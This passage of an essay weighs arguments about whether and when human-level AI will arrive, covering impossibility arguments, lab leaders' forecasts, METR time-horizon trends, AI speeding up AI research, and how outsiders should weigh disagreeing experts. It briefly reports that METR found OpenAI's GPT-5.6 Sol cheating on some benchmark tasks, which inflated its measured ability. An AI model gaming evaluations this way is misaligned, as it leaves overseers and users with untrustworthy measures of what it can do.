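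Their argument would show that human-level AI is impossible in practice if steps 2 and 3 were true. Rapaport thinks it shows at best that statistical learning won't be enough by itself. That conclusion rules out only one method, and the AAAI survey suggests that many AI researchers already accept it.

### Dettmers on the limits of hardware

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who works on making models run efficiently, published the blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. The news site OODA Loop put his view more cautiously in a brief with the same title, writing that AGI "may never emerge" because the idea ignores physical limits on computation, such as energy.

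Dettmers starts from the fact that a computer has to move data to where it does the calculation. This takes more time and energy as the distance grows, and only a little memory fits close to a processor. Chip designers have found ways around the problem, such as storing numbers with fewer digits, but each works only once, and Dettmers thinks they have used up most of them. Meanwhile, steady improvement in AI requires exponentially growing resources. He concluded that laboratories had perhaps one or two years of scaling left before further gains became impractical.

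The exponential growth is the important part. Suppose each equal step in ability takes ten times as much computing power, and chips have stopped getting better. If the latest model cost $1 billion to train, the next three steps would cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. If AGI were ten steps away, nobody would ever pay for it.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist who also works on efficient AI, replied that month in a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He argued that today's systems use only a fraction of the computing power their chips can deliver, and that the models then in use had been trained on older hardware and didn't yet reflect the effect of newer, larger clusters. Both points suggest that Dettmers underestimated how much scaling was left, although neither removes the limit.

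A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb, so human-level intelligence is physically possible with very little energy. Dettmers could fairly answer that a brain is built quite differently from a graphics chip, but then his argument is about present hardware and methods. With a new method, each step might multiply the cost by two instead of ten. Ten steps from a $1 billion model would then cost about $1 trillion instead of $10 quintillion.

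Dettmers argues that human-level AI is impossible in practice, and his argument depends on quantities that engineers can measure. He also predicts that rapid progress will end within two years, by the end of 2027. Models improved rapidly in 2026, which doesn't contradict that prediction. If progress is still rapid in 2028, he will have been wrong about the timing, though progress could still reach a limit later.

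### Searle's Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back other characters. The rules are so good that people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, but Searle doesn't understand a word. The argument he draws from this is short:

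1. A computer program only manipulates symbols according to their form.
2. Understanding requires grasping what symbols mean.
3. Manipulating symbols by their form isn't enough to grasp their meaning, as the man in the room shows.
4. So running a program isn't enough for understanding.

Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that the memorised rules would amount to a second mind in his brain, one that doesn't share its knowledge with him. The two sides disagree about whether a person can fail to notice understanding in his own head, and no experiment has settled the question.

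Forecasters don't need to know who is right, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If a customer in Chengdu asked the room about a late parcel, she would get a helpful reply whether or not anything inside understood her. So if human-level AI means a machine that can do what people can do, the argument doesn't support "never" in any of the four senses described earlier. It would support "never" only if the definition also required real understanding, and even then only for machines that have nothing but a program. Searle thought machines could think, since, as Rapaport notes, he counted our bodies and brains as machines.

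### What is a scientist's bare "impossible" worth?

Most people who hear that AGI is impossible hear only that a professor said so, without the argument. People who distrust such statements often mention Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers of his time. Around the time of the Wright brothers' first flight in December 1903, Newcomb wrote that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical machine for flying people long distances. One of his reasons was that doubling a flying machine's length gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight. By October 1905, the Wrights had flown 24 miles in an aircraft made mostly of wood and cloth, with a petrol engine.

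The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke used Newcomb as an example in his book *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He proposed the maxim that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, but very probably wrong when he says it is impossible.

Distinguished scientists have also been right that something was impossible decades before anyone could prove it. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or solutions to three ancient ruler-and-compass problems: squaring the circle, doubling the cube and trisecting an angle. Mathematicians proved two of the three impossible in 1837 and the other in 1882. Physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and nobody has built a perpetual motion machine.

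The examples of Newcomb and the Academy don't show how often such statements are right. Suppose scientists have called 1,000 inventions impossible and were right about 950. The 50 mistakes would be more than enough to fill a chapter like Clarke's. If the scientists had been right about only 500, the chapter could be the same. A list of famous mistakes is about equally likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

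Mistaken claims that a machine is impossible are also easier to find than correct ones. When someone builds the machine, newspapers report it and historians look up who had ruled it out, but people forget who was right about the machines that never got built. Even a systematic collection, like Wang and Potter's database of AI predictions, would give an error rate that depended on whether it included every crank's invention that a professor had dismissed.

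A useful test of such an argument is whether a new method could get around the obstacle. No new design can make perpetual motion possible, because conservation of energy applies to every machine. Newcomb's claim about flying machines covered only what was known in 1903. Landgrebe and Smith put AGI in the same class as perpetual motion, but in a passage that Rapaport quotes, they write that complex systems don't fit "any known type of mathematical model", which is the same qualification that Newcomb made. Nobody has found a law of nature that human-level AI would break, and human brains already show that matter can be intelligent, as birds showed that heavy things can fly.

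An expert's claim that human-level AI is impossible is some evidence even when the expert gives no reason. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 10% chance that human-level AI will never be feasible, and then hears a computer scientist call it impossible. She thinks he would be three times as likely to say this if it were impossible than if it were possible, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Then she learns that his only reason is the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, and she is convinced by Guerzhoy's objection to step 2. She should now return to roughly 10%, however distinguished the computer scientist is.

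## How strong is the case that human-level AI is near?

Even if every argument for "never" fails, human-level AI could still be a century away. Forecasters who expect it within a few years need evidence of their own. They mostly point to how fast AI's abilities are growing, and to signs that AI has begun to speed up the research that improves it.

### Who expects it soon, and what they mean

Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it would arrive around 2030, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In October 2026 he said it was two to three years away, which means 2028 or 2029. The far end of his range moved from 2035 to 2029 in ten months. The Free Press Journal (2026) notes that outlets disagree about some of the figures he gave between December and October.

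Hassabis uses a demanding definition, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed "Einstein Test" for it is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has hardly changed his forecast. He puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, now 13 months away, at better than even. By that he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. That is easier to achieve than Hassabis's version, since a typical person couldn't have discovered general relativity. Legg wrote on his blog in 2009 that the most likely year for roughly human-level AI was 2025 and that his average was 2028, and he repeated those numbers at the end of 2011. He chose the date so long ago that neither the excitement nor the evidence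 of 2026 can explain it.

Dwarkesh Patel now expects human-level AI sooner than he did in 2025, when he told the Limitless Podcast that AGI had a 60% chance of arriving by 2040. In a video essay on 13 November 2026, he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away at most, and possibly a couple of months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 (quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*).

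Patel had been arguing for a year and a half that AI models are less productive because they can't learn the way people do. He still believes this, but he now thinks AI will soon do the research that fixes the problem.

Two weeks after his essay, Patel asked Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil what they expected in 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

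### How Kokotajlo's dates have moved

Press accounts of Kokotajlo's forecasts conflict. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that recent news articles contained substantial errors. Their own blog posts are a better record, but the milestone they forecast changes from post to post. One milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Another is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is more capable. A company that had one would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

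| Date of post | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

These dates reverse an earlier shift, since the AI Futures Project says its timelines got longer over 2025. The August and November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

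The April revision came partly from new measurements. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's time horizons were growing faster than Kokotajlo had thought, so he cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. But he also cut the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. On a simple extrapolation, this second cut shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

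*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive by separately extrapolating time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, but he had guessed the settings for all three, so the results weren't independent. Less than three months later, METR published evidence that AI was speeding up AI research by much more than the group's model had predicted. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

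After that surprise, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all moved their forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which matches the best experts at virtually all cognitive work, will arrive before 2028. Forecasters should update when something surprises them, but a date that moves by about a year in three months, mostly because of one report, could easily move again. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes superintelligence in 2027 seriously but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at under 50%.

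### Extrapolating the time horizon

The time horizon is the easiest trend to extrapolate. In May 2026, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, at 80% success. A working month is about 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every d months, the wait in months is

d × log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75d.

With Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months, AI would reach month-long tasks after 23 months, in April 2028. With the seven months that METR originally estimated for 2019 to 2025, it would reach them in September 2029.

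*METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Laboratories have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes on practice tasks. They could expand it very fast while it used little of their computing power, but once it takes up a sizable share, it can't grow much faster than their total computing power.

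The starting point is as uncertain as the doubling time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the companies' own research work. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, task length would have to double 9.3 times to reach a working month.

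| Doubling time | Month-long tasks, from METR's 3.1 hours | Month-long tasks, from OpenAI's 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | January 2028 | July 2029 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | March 2032 |
| 12 months | February 2032 | January 2036 |

Part of the gap between the two columns may come from how people time the tasks. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam accepts that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times faster. He estimates that benchmark trends put the time horizon of current models at 33 times OpenAI's real figure. If timing explains a factor of ten, the remaining factor is 3.3, less than two doublings.

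Naam's other finding is stronger evidence against early dates. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend implied. Four months is a short period, but if that pace continues, the lower rows of the table are a better guide than the upper ones.

METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, and had estimated how long the others take.

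In June, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these estimates reliable. The highest is already longer than a working month. Growing from the lowest to the highest would take more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half at Kokotajlo's pace.

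### From long software tasks to all cognitive work

An AI that completes month-long software projects four times in five wouldn't meet any of the definitions of human-level AI described earlier, and might not even be an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's threshold of one year is 3.6 doublings away, which moves the forecast based on four-month doublings from April 2028 to mid-2029. Lifland and colleagues said in August that they don't know which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough.

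Going from software to all cognitive work also requires assuming that progress will carry over. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result. A month of a school principal's work has neither. Programmers can test their code hundreds of times a day, while the principal may not find out for years whether she handled an angry parent well.

The extrapolation also treats a job as a series of separate tasks. An employee in her second year is useful largely because of what she learned in her first, such as which supplier is always late. An AI could be excellent at every month-long project it starts from scratch and still be a poor replacement for her.

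Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research, and they expect the automated researchers to develop whatever else human-level AI requires. They don't claim that the software trend alone will lead to it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI already does some of the work of AI research. If that makes research faster, better AI will arrive sooner and do more of the work, which will speed up research again. People disagree about how strong this loop is.

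The best evidence so far comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, and guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

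If the pace rose by 0.9 and AI caused 80% of that, AI alone raised the pace by about 0.7, which gives roughly the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own warnings about the estimate. The index may exaggerate how much the models have improved, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

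If progress stayed at 1.7 times its old pace, what used to take ten years would still take almost six. So anyone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 must believe either that little progress remains or that the speed-up will keep growing. Lifland and colleagues believe both, but one of their simplest models reaches that milestone by the end of 2027 even without further acceleration, because it assumes that AI's judgment about which experiments to run is quite close to that of good human researchers.

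The date their August method gives depends heavily on programmers' self-reports. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. His lower bound for the current speed-up was 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study. Starting from a gain of 0.04 instead of 1 delays the date to spring 2030.

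Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive. METR treats this figure as very weak evidence. The staff put little effort into their answers, and employees feeling 12 times as productive doesn't mean the company as a whole works 12 times as fast.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

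A simplified version of the loop shows why the forecasts differ so much. Suppose one improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large, which produces another r times as large as that, and so on. The total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r), as long as r is below 1.

With r = 0.2, the loop adds a quarter to the original improvement. With r = 0.8, the total improvement is five times the original. At r = 1 the sum has no limit, so improvements keep accumulating until something outside the loop, such as a shortage of chips, stops them.

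In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argued in September that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simplified version, that puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. One of his reasons was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's report has since weakened that reason. He also argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each further step of progress needs more money and computing power than the last, and those reasons still stand.

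The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that progress is getting more expensive, and that increased spending explains much of the acceleration. This may be compatible with METR's finding about training, because laboratories also spend on experiments, data and staff. But if Garicano and Imas are right, AI has contributed less to the acceleration than METR suggests.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely AI is to keep improving its own software through many rounds, on a roughly fixed stock of chips, before the gains run out. Erdil gives that a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. METR's staff have also produced cautious estimates. In February, its researcher Thomas Kwa built a model with eight parameters that put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR.

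Patel expects AI to advance in AI research as it has in mathematics, because it can check its results in both. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his calculation that an automated researcher, working day and night at about ten times human speed, would do roughly 50 times as much each week as a person. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company with 50 times as many ideas and the same number of chips will leave most of those ideas untested. For this reason, the AI Futures Project said in February that doubling the speed of coding makes research as a whole much less than twice as fast.

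In a comment on Patel's essay, Cindy Wu objects that researchers must first define a measure worth improving that AI can't game, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that advances on one task tend to help with others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it also turned out to be good at producing text and images.

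This is a good answer about research methods, but it is less convincing about human-level AI, because a model can improve on all these measures and still lack something an employer needs. Patel himself says that GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did, but that it can't be his video editor.

### More computing power

Growth in computing power is an older argument for early dates, and it doesn't depend on the loop. The world's supply of computing capacity for AI grew about a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and spring 2026, or nearly fivefold a year, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). If AI abilities keep growing with computing capacity, a few more years could bring very large gains even if human researchers get no faster.

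Much of this growth came from resources that already existed. Before ChatGPT, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. Huge amounts of text were already digital. Companies can make these gains only once, and after that they have to build new factories and find new data. The AI Futures Project also expects training compute to grow more slowly.

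More chips haven't always meant bigger training runs either. As of February, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than OpenAI's for GPT-4.5 a year earlier. Models still improved a great deal in that year. This is evidence against the view that progress must stop when training runs stop growing, but it also makes forecasts based on computing power alone less reliable.

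### What AI still does badly

An AI model solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Three years earlier, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Patel uses this contrast to show how suddenly an ability can arrive. Sceptics can use the same result to show how uneven AI's abilities are, because a person that good at maths could also learn to edit a video.

Patel once wrongly expected that an AI capable of one impressive result would be capable of everything else. In *Grant Sanderson*, he recalls asking Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, whether a machine that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would simply be AGI. Sanderson said three years ago that it would be another benchmark, like those AI had already passed. AI won gold in 2025 without becoming AGI, as Sanderson had predicted.

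The clearest ability missing from current AI is probably learning on the job. In April, Hassabis listed this, along with memory and unreliable reasoning, among the problems researchers must fix before AGI arrives. His date therefore assumes that researchers will solve these problems within three years, and he can't know how long that will take.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this limitation matters less than it seems, because a model can learn from material it reads during a task. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (Zvi, 2026) reports that he places this kind of learning somewhere between human short-term and long-term memory. A company could give the model a year of emails and notes at the start of every job. That might work well for a translator's glossary, but less well for a skill learned by practice. Kokotajlo argues instead that automated AI research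 will remove the limitation soon after such research begins. That works only if AI can automate the research while it still has the limitation.

Tasks that nobody can easily check are a harder problem, because training depends on rewarding good answers. Amodei puts the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and these tasks are one reason he isn't more certain. But he argues that models trained on checkable tasks also improve at others, and that many jobs break down into parts that someone can check.

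The mathematical results of 2026 support part of this reply because they show that training can produce original ideas. But a computer can check every step of a proof, so these results provide little evidence about work where experts disagree over what a good answer is.

Slow adoption is another common objection. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right, but this is an objection to forecasts about jobs and the economy. Hassabis could have AGI in 2028 while most offices still used older software. Narayanan also allows that AI's self-improvement could make his predictions wrong, so his disagreement with Kokotajlo is partly about the same self-improvement loop.

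### What the laboratories know

Outsiders can't see much of the evidence that human-level AI is near. In an interview that Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reproduces, Patel describes a conversation with an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. The employee said this forecast came from inside information, but when Patel asked whether that was a new model or a test result, the employee replied, "I can't talk about it."

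Such a remark should move an outsider only slightly. Suppose Lena gives a 20% chance that AI will beat human researchers within nine months. She thinks an enthusiastic employee would have a 50% chance of talking this way if that were going to happen and a 40% chance if it weren't, because many people at AI laboratories believe in their work. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so her estimate rises from 20% to about 24%.

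METR's report deserves more weight because outside researchers saw the data and drew their own conclusions. They had scores for several unreleased models. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these scores rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Scores for public models alone would leave that possibility open.

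But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to verify. Critics also doubt that METR can be a real check on a company whose cooperation it needs, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

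METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was simply exaggerating, because a company that only wanted to impress investors would probably have overstated the acceleration.

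Zvi complains that people should have believed insiders earlier. Lab staff had been saying for months that research was speeding up, while the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected it to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Insiders seem to have been right about the direction. The AI Futures Project sensibly gives their opinions some weight. If nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so it must be at least weak evidence for it that some of them do.

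However, people with inside knowledge still disagree. Erdil works at one of the leading laboratories, but his median estimate for full automation is 2040. He may not know what Anthropic's staff know, but he has seen far more than most people who expect AGI in 2027. Insiders know most about how the next model performs, and they have no secret data on how many further problems will turn up between that model and one that can do everything.

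If Lena thinks METR's findings were three times as likely if AI will soon beat human researchers as if it won't, her probability that it will should rise from 24% to about 49%. She shouldn't raise it again when she hears that Kokotajlo and Lifland now predict earlier dates, because METR's report was their biggest single reason for the change. As Anthropic releases the models that METR saw, anyone will be able to test whether they are as good as the report implied, but not whether AI caused their rapid improvement.

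## What should an outsider believe when experts disagree?

Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Peter Denning thinks human-level AI may never come. Most people who hear both forecasts can't check the reasoning behind either. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this problem of a novice faced with two experts. A novice has no opinions of her own on the subject, or none that she trusts, so she can't judge the experts by how much they agree with her.

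Goldman compares the outsider to a juror who didn't see the crime and must choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence an outsider might use to judge experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

### What a novice can check

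Outsiders have trouble judging the arguments because they depend on claims that only specialists can check, such as how long a task the newest model can complete. But outsiders can watch how each expert handles objections. Goldman thinks an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than a rival who keeps leaving them unanswered. This test slightly favors Rapaport, because Landgrebe and Smith's later paper didn't answer him by name. The test is weak, though, because Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that someone debates well, and it takes some expertise to tell a real answer from an evasive one.

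Credentials show that other experts once approved of someone's knowledge. Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which is excellent evidence that he understands AI. But no university or prize committee certifies people's ability to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows the right answers to test them against. Goldman distinguishes people who know the true answers in a field from those who know only the evidence and what others think of it. A novice can find plenty of people who know the evidence about AGI, but she can't yet tell which of them are right about the date.

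Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of published cancer drug studies in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Many people who forecast AGI also gain if others believe them. Goldman worries more about biases that affect a whole field, because researchers who compete with other fields for money may all exaggerate their results, and colleagues who share the bias can't provide an independent check.

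Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Few people today can check an astronomer's claim that an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone standing there then will see whether it was right. After several such successes, even a novice can tell that astronomers know something she doesn't. AGI forecasters have no such successes with AGI itself, and their records on short-term questions haven't shown whose long-range forecasts to trust.

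### Which field the experts come from

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested this and found that it didn't work. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as an example of a trespasser, an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks the evidence or the skills.

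Trespassing is hard to avoid on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, takes paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The question of when AGI will arrive is an even clearer example. Machine learning researchers know what the systems can do, cognitive scientists study the human abilities the systems must match, economists study investment and adoption, philosophers clarify what would count as intelligence, and forecasters have practice with probabilities. By Ballantyne's standard, almost everyone who confidently gives a date is trespassing on other fields.

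Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to add. This sometimes works for AGI, since a researcher who forecasts only when a system will exist can ignore most of labor economics. Another is that evidence from the trespasser's own field settles the question. A sound proof that AGI is impossible would do that, because chip supply would no longer matter. Nobody has produced such a proof.

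The last defence is that the trespasser's skills carry over. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys fired air guns at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly when the experimenters moved the target to a new depth. But skills often fail to carry over when the new problem looks different. In another experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare, although the two had the same structure. Superforecasters could reasonably hope that their skill at forecasting elections and wars would carry over to AI, but the 2.3% chance they gave AI of winning olympiad gold suggests that it didn't carry over completely.

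The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects to what he sees as a demand that people stick to their own fields, and asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That is a good question about AGI, because no field has a clear claim to the subject. A machine learning researcher can't fairly dismiss an economist as an outsider when AGI's arrival date depends partly on money. But Ballantyne wants people to be less confident in their answers to questions outside their fields, not to stop investigating them. That advice is just as sensible when no field has a clear claim to the question.

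His best remedy is for people from different fields to work together. He also allows experts to make conditional claims, because they can say what follows if another field's answer is yes without claiming to know that answer. An outsider can combine these claims with forecasts from the other field. Suppose a chip analyst gives a 70% chance that computing power will keep growing at its recent pace until 2035, and an AI researcher gives a 50% chance of AGI by then if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The combined probability of AGI by 2035 is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 38%.

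Reports of what "experts" expect often don't mention that the experts come from different fields. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight* contrasted technology companies' claims with expert sentiment, which it took from LEAP's panel of experts from different fields. A panel with more economists might have given a different average even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Why counting heads misleads

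Having more experts on one side does not always mean there is more evidence for that side. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even if the guru is usually right, a thousand followers who agree with him are no better as evidence than the guru alone.

He proves this with likelihood ratios. Suppose Xia and Yusuf both predict AGI by 2035. Their joint ratio is

If Xia makes a prediction and Yusuf agrees, an outsider should multiply their prior odds that the prediction is true by [P(Xia predicts it | true) / P(Xia predicts it | false)] × [P(Yusuf agrees | Xia predicts it, true) / P(Yusuf agrees | Xia predicts it, false)].

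Suppose Xia is 60% likely to make this prediction if it is true and 30% likely if it is false, a ratio of 2. If Yusuf repeats 80% of what Xia says without checking it, he is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. His part of the formula is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so his agreement adds nothing. If he instead checks her reasoning, and would agree 80% of the time when she is right but only 40% when she is wrong, his part is 2 and their combined ratio is 4. Yusuf doesn't need evidence of his own to be useful, as long as he would catch some of Xia's mistakes.

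Claims about AGI forecasts get copied too. Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts predicted no differently from non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet column, as both men accepted in 2016. Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding in 2026. A reader who saw it in both places might think two teams had reached it independently. Language models drafted most of the RAND review, and its human authors checked every citation against the original source, but that check can't reveal a correction published elsewhere.

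Most experts are neither complete copies of one another nor completely independent. A standard formula from statistics shows how much difference this makes. Suppose n experts each estimate the date of AGI, their errors have the same variance σ², and the average correlation between two experts' errors is r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same error. The average of the n estimates has an error variance of

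σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With m fully independent experts, it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 300 experts with an average correlation of 0.3, m is 300 / (1 + 299 × 0.3) = 300 / 90.7, or about 3.3. Adding more experts of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r. At the same correlation, m would also be about 3.3 for the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, while a dozen people with a correlation of 0.1 would give an m of 5.7.

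The formula assumes that everyone's errors are typically the same size and that we take a plain average, so it is only a rough guide to surveys that report medians. It also ignores any error that all experts would make every time. If the whole field tends to put AGI 15 years too late, the average of even a million opinions will still be 15 years too late. The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation between errors about AGI until AGI arrives. The correlation is unlikely to be zero, though, since experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress on all four AI questions in the XPT. A large survey can still accurately measure when researchers believe AGI will come, even if they are wrong.

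The real correlation could be high among people who discuss timelines with one another. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspects that few of them have worked out their own view, and that everyone's knowledge may come from the same ten or so people. Suppose 300 people are split into ten groups of 30, each with one independent thinker and 29 people who copy that thinker. Each person's error then matches those of 29 others and is unrelated to those of the remaining 270, so the average correlation is 29/299. The formula gives 300 / (1 + 29) = 10, the number of independent thinkers. Clarke wants people who state a timeline to say whom they are deferring to, so that listeners don't count the same opinion twice.

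A minority can deserve more trust than a majority if its members are more reliable or reached their view more independently. Goldman says he wouldn't side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if creationists outnumbered them, because he thinks creationists depend more on a few leaders.

### When equally good experts disagree

Sometimes none of Goldman's tests favors either expert. Philosophers call two people peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when they reach different answers.

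David Christensen thinks that peers who disagree should usually move their opinions towards each other. He imagines two friends, equally good at arithmetic, splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. The friend who got $43 should surely become much less confident, because one of them has made a mistake and she has no reason to think it was him. Adam Elga adds that if she stuck to her own answer every time, she could eventually reach the absurd conclusion that she was the better calculator, just by counting every disagreement as his mistake.

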